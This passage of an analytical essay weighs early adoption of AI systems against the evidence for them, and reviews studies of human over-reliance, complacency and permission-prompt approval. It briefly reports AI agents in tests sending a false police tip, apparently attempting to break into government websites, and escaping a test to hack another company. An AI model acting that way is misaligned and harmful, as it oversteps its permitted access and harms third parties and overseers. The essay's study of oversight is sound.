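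Police software marked the tip as spam, so no detective wasted time on it. But the model sent it on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, 72 days later. The police department called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic had a complete record of the model's actions and could have found the tip the same day if someone had looked. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company began reviewing its transcripts in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test and hacked another company.

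Anthropic considers the impact minimal and these actions much less serious than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. That seems fair. It has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, moved some tests offline and built tools to detect and block this kind of behaviour. For the website owners, though, the tests already amounted to real use of the model. Tests without internet access are safer for them but provide less evidence about how a model behaves on real websites, where customers will use it.

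### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who bears the loss | Must a regulator approve? | How soon does failure show? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model | Patients | Hospitals used it without approval | Only when someone compares alerts with records, which took three years | No, if the patient dies |
| AI note-taking | Patients and insurers, and doctors who waste time | No | At once for errors the doctor notices, much later for billing | Usually |
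| Utah's prescription renewals | Patients, and Doctronic if they sue | Yes | Days to months | Sometimes |
| Driver assistance | Drivers and other road users | No | At once for a crash, years for a pattern | No, if someone dies |
| Robotaxis in California | Passengers and other road users, and the company | Yes | At once for a crash, years for a death rate | No, if someone dies |
| OpenClaw | Mostly the user | No | Within minutes, if she is watching | Sometimes |
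| Anthropic's tests | Owners of websites | No | After 72 days for the false tip | Mostly |

The risk of severe or permanent harm doesn't by itself predict cautious adoption. Companies sold sepsis-detection software and Autopilot widely before outsiders had much evidence about either, even though a missed case of sepsis or a crash can kill. It also doesn't seem to matter much whether other people bear the loss, since patients and pedestrians are at risk in both the careless and the careful cases.

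The two systems that needed state approval were also introduced more cautiously. In Utah, a doctor had to review each decision by Doctronic's AI at first, and in California, robotaxis had to start with a safety driver in the car. This link is partly true by definition, because requiring approval is a form of caution. Only these two systems needed approval because they are meant to replace a doctor or a driver, who must be licensed, so the companies had to ask the state for permission. Epic's model, the scribes and Autopilot leave a doctor or driver in charge, at least officially, so their makers could sell them without asking.

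The co-founder who argued with Sotala expected managers to prefer AI that only advises, because someone would still be responsible for the decision. These cases suggest that keeping a person responsible also lets advisory systems spread on weaker evidence. It also hides their failures. When Epic's model missed a case, the doctor seemed to have missed it, and it took a study of 38,455 hospital stays to show how often the model had given no warning.

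Failures that show quickly don't seem to make people wait before adopting a system, but they can shorten the time it stays in use if somebody has the power to stop it. California took 22 days to suspend Cruise, while Autopilot's recall took eight years. Yue stopped her agent within minutes because she happened to be watching it. Automated trading is in between, since regulators don't approve each program but require brokers to be able to shut it down.

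Seven cases can't show how common any of these patterns is. Most are well known because something went wrong or a state did something for the first time, and uneventful adoptions rarely attract investigators. Refusals are even harder to find. If 100 hospitals considered a faulty tool and 95 turned it down, researchers would probably study the five that bought it. To estimate how often people use AI systems before the evidence supports it, researchers would have to list every system that hospitals or carmakers considered, including the ones they rejected, and record what evidence they had at the time.

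## Whether users correct their reliance after adoption

A firm that adopts an AI system too early loses less if it soon learns when to check the system's answers. Suppose the firm in the worked example starts using a system with a 10% error rate and doesn't check the answers, so it loses an average of $22 a task. If it notices the losses after five weeks and adds the $5 check, it has lost about $1,100, which it earns back over the next 22 weeks. If it never notices, it loses about $11,400 a year. The argument for relying on a system before it has earned trust is much stronger if most adopters notice and correct such mistakes within weeks.

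### Signs that users learn

Anthropic's records of how people supervise Claude Code are some of the best field evidence that users adapt. Anthropic collected them in late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default but let them choose to approve everything automatically. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience chose automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving every step.

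Anthropic's own staff seem to have adapted too. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the product also improved during those months, so they may have needed to intervene less.

The customer figures compare people with different amounts of experience, and those unhappy with Claude Code had probably left before their 750th session. Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let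 more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. That could be sensible if Claude is usually right, but Anthropic's figures don't include the errors that users missed.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 students answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. For each student, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the student learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the student. It persuaded 95% of students if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong.

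The students therefore learned something from only four conversations. But most still followed an adviser that had been wrong every time, perhaps because they had felt unsure about the last question.

### Learning without the answers

When Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment without telling students the correct answers, the adviser's record made almost no difference. The adviser persuaded 90% of students if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong. A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get the correct answers or not. This time the last question was one the student had answered correctly and felt about 95% sure of, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many of the students who talked with the adviser gave up their correct answer.

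| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Students learned the correct answers** | 67% | 21% |
| **Students did not learn them** | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row is small enough to be chance. Students relied heavily on the adviser from the beginning, before it had proved itself, and relied on it less only when they had evidence that it was wrong.

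Feedback protected students from the bad adviser, but those who had learned from it that the good adviser was reliable were the most likely to believe that adviser's first mistake. Their trust was reasonable, because the adviser had been right all four times and they had just found out that they were wrong about two other questions they had felt sure of. A firm whose system is usually right can likewise expect its staff to miss some of the rare errors, because they have correctly learned that the system is good.

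The participants were all students, and few users will meet an adviser that is wrong every time. But the participants also got immediate, effortless feedback, which is rare too. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) explains why lawyers often get no such feedback. A lawyer can look up a case that an AI system has cited and discover that it doesn't exist. But if the system leaves out an important precedent, nothing in the draft shows that it is missing, and she can find it only by redoing the research.

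Lawyers have had many warnings about invented cases, and a database of incidents in which AI made up material for court filings now has more than 2,293 entries. The total doesn't show whether individual lawyers learn from their mistakes, because many more lawyers now use AI. In one survey, the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year. New York's courts rely on careful human review to prevent AI errors, but Williams found no body of evidence on how often lawyers catch these errors before they do harm.

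### Complacency

People tend to check a system less after a long run of correct output, so they are more likely to miss the occasional error. Researchers call this automation complacency, and they worried about it long before language models existed. Mehrotra and colleagues describe work by Knee and Schryver, who thought that operators could develop "blind reliance" on machines that performed consistently well at tasks the operators didn't fully understand.

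Complacency can cancel out the benefit of a better system. In the worked example, the $5 check catches 80% of errors, so with an error rate of 10% the firm misses errors in 2% of tasks and makes an average of $5 a task. Suppose the developer reduces the error rate to 4%, but the reviewer, who now sees far fewer errors, becomes less attentive and catches only 40% of them. The firm then misses errors in 2.4% of tasks and makes an average of $4.60 a task, instead of the $11 it would have made if the reviewer had still caught 80%.

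Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, designed a field experiment with recruiters to test what happens as AI assistance improves. According to the school's HBS AI Institute, he reasons that people have less incentive to make an effort when the AI is better. He warns that workers whose AI seems too good may start "falling asleep at the wheel" and follow its recommendations without thinking.

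Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so in a study of 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

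Anthropic published these figures in August 2026, when it was replacing human approval with an automatic check as the default on several of its plans, so it had a reason to stress how badly people do. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code. That may explain why they caught so few commands, but it doesn't as easily explain why they caught fewer as the session went on. A check this poor can leave a firm worse off than no check. At an error rate of 4%, the $5 check pays for itself only if it catches at least 31% of errors. If the firm's reviewer caught 13.6%, the firm would make about $0.38 a task, compared with $3.20 without the reviewer.

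The testers' results also make it seem more reasonable for experienced users to turn on automatic approval, since the safeguard they give up may not have been protecting them much.

### Knowing more about AI

People might rely on AI more sensibly as they become familiar with it in general. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. It focused on automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability justifies. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or completely obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave them a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

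Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people who knew least about AI and had used it least changed their answers 20% of the time after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. They think people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI, while people with more knowledge recognise its limits. If individuals go through the same stages, new adopters will rely on AI too much for a while and then correct themselves.

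The study can't show that users correct their reliance after adoption, because it compared different people rather than following the same people over time. Few participants were near the top of the scale. The rates also count changes to right and wrong answers alike, so someone who ignored good advice would look as careful as someone who rejected bad advice. There is some better evidence of learning among people who had done badly in the practice rounds. Their accuracy in using AI advice rose with their background in AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

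People also took their own ability into account. Those who got every practice question wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

### Workers who know the risk and still don't check

Even a worker who knows exactly how reliable an AI system is may have good reasons of her own not to check its work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system, or give it to the system and check the result. If she checks, she chooses how much effort to put in, and she redoes the task herself when she finds an error. In the model, the AI doesn't change, the worker knows how reliable it is, and she does whatever is best for her. Her employer gains more from success and loses more from failure than she does, but bears only part of the burden of her effort.

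With the paper's standard numbers, she succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. A success is worth 8 to her and a failure costs her 6. If doing the task by hand costs her 1 in effort, her average result is

0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5.

Giving the task to the AI without checking is worth 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1, so she won't do that. Whether she should use the AI and check its work depends on how good she is at finding its errors. Suppose that, with the same effort, one worker would find 34.4% of the AI's errors and another would find 35.1%. According to the model, the first does every task by hand and the second delegates every task to the AI. This is because each task a worker delegates changes her average result by the same amount, so it is best for her to delegate all of them or none.

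The second worker gains slightly from delegating, averaging 3.52 instead of 3.5. But she succeeds at 74.3% of tasks instead of 75%, and her employer is a little worse off. The loss can be larger when a worker can't find the AI's errors at all. Such a worker does the tasks by hand while the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating without checking is worth 3.8 to her, so she delegates everything, and her success rate drops from 75% to 70%.

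In a variant of the model where each additional task delegated burdens the worker more than the last, the change is gradual instead of sudden. In another variant, workers who overestimate the AI delegate even more, so learning its true error rate does help, but it doesn't give the worker the same interests as her employer.

The paper illustrates the model with a clinician who read chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician agreed with experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 of 38 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI alone did so in 14. With the AI, the clinician needed about a third less time but, by the model's estimate, caught only about 9% of the AI's errors.

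### How over-reliance spreads

Colleagues also influence whether people check. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who each face 100 tasks. On each task, a person can work alone, accept the AI's answer or check it, depending on how good she believes the AI is. She learns how good the answer was only if she checks it; otherwise, she gets a vaguer impression that is usually more favorable to the AI.

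Each person can also see how many of her colleagues accept AI answers unchecked. Biswas makes doing the same more attractive by the amount

s × π,

where π is the share of those colleagues who did so on the previous task and s is the strength of their influence. A correct answer is worth 1. When tasks were hard, the AI was poor and s was zero, people checked 29% of the time. When s was 0.6, they checked 0.2% of the time. Simply learning from colleagues' experiences had no such effect. It made people's opinions of the AI more alike, but left the average level of over-reliance about the same.

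Biswas then set s at 0.3 and tried three remedies. The last column shows how much people lost on average by not making the best choice.

| Remedy | Share of tasks checked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| People see when colleagues check | 100% | 0.07 |
| Unchecked use has 40% less influence | 17% | 0.20 |
| Checking costs a quarter as much | 12% | 0.24 |

Making checking easier helped surprisingly little, but Biswas chose the strength of these effects and didn't measure them in a workplace. In the most successful remedy, seeing colleagues check had more than three times as much influence as seeing them not check. When Biswas reduced the influence of seeing colleagues check, people in the model checked less. The model also keeps the AI's quality and the network of colleagues fixed. It gives firms a reason to try making checks visible, but it can't predict how well that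 would work.

### What keeps a poor choice in place

In the main simulations, people who began by trusting the AI ended up checking it as often as people who didn't. If that were true of a real office, employees would start checking again once the pressure from colleagues disappeared. But a firm that has reorganised its work around an AI system has other obstacles to going back.

One reason a firm may keep relying on an error-prone system is the cost of replacing the people it dismissed. Suppose the firm has dismissed its clerk, and finding and training another would cost $10,000. If its managers look two years ahead, or 1,040 tasks, that comes to about $9.62 a task. Before adopting the system, the firm should have refused to use it unchecked at any error rate above 4.8%. Now, at error rates up to about 7%, it is cheaper to keep using the system than to hire a new clerk. The firm might do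 better to check the answers, but the clerk may have been the only person who could spot the errors.

People who use AI at work can lose their skills. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026), a study of a questionnaire on dependence on language models, distinguishes using a model to save effort from needing it for tasks one could previously do alone. A 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests that experienced doctors can lose skills in this way. Before the centres introduced AI that points out suspicious growths, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without AI. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the patients may explain some of the decline.

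The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. In a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that access to an ordinary chatbot raised scores on maths practice problems by 48%. When the students later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The students had failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one, which may be harder for an employer to notice.

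Software engineers could face the same risk. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) reports a survey in which most engineers said they wouldn't use a language model's code in live systems without human review. But about half often or very often turned to a language model before documentation or colleagues, and senior engineers did so noticeably less than others. The survey didn't measure skill, but if less experienced engineers are learning less as a result, their employers will eventually have fewer people who can do the review that most respondents consider necessary.

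Software settings can also preserve an early decision. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the tool not to ask again about a type of command. Someone who does this after a week of good results may not reconsider when the work becomes riskier.

### Remedies and their cost

Telling people whether the advice was right made a large difference in the students' experiment, but the researchers already had the answers, and the firm would have to pay for them. Having a person redo one task in ten, at $20 each, would cost the firm $20 a week. With an error rate of 4%, this would find only about two errors a year, too few to keep a reviewer alert.

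Warnings take much less time. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports experiments set in a medical context in which warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's biases as their own. But a general caution may not be enough. Jones and colleagues told their students that the adviser might sometimes be wrong and that they should think critically, but many still followed its wrong answers. Kim and Liao's medical search engine, which expressed doubt about individual answers, did help people get more questions right.

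Some interfaces make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar designs reduced over-reliance, but people disliked the most effective ones. Such designs can also take a lot of time. If the clinician had to read every X-ray alone before seeing the AI's opinion, the AI would no longer save time, and the firm would lose its $20 on every task. This remedy therefore makes sense mainly for a few tasks where an error would be very expensive.

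A firm can also ask people to review fewer but more important decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. This doesn't prove that people examine plans more carefully, since plans may need changing more often. But reading one plan takes less time than answering 50 requests, and by the 50th request the testers had almost stopped catching dangerous commands.

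American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a proposal that companies plant errors in AI output and record whether reviewers notice them. The proposal is untested, but it would be cheap. If the firm added one planted error a week to its ten real tasks, each extra check would cost $5. At an error rate of 4%, the reviewer would then see an error about once in eight tasks instead of once in 25. After 60 weeks, the firm would know the share of planted errors the reviewer catches to within about ten percentage points. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones, however, and the firm can't plant kinds of error it doesn't know about.
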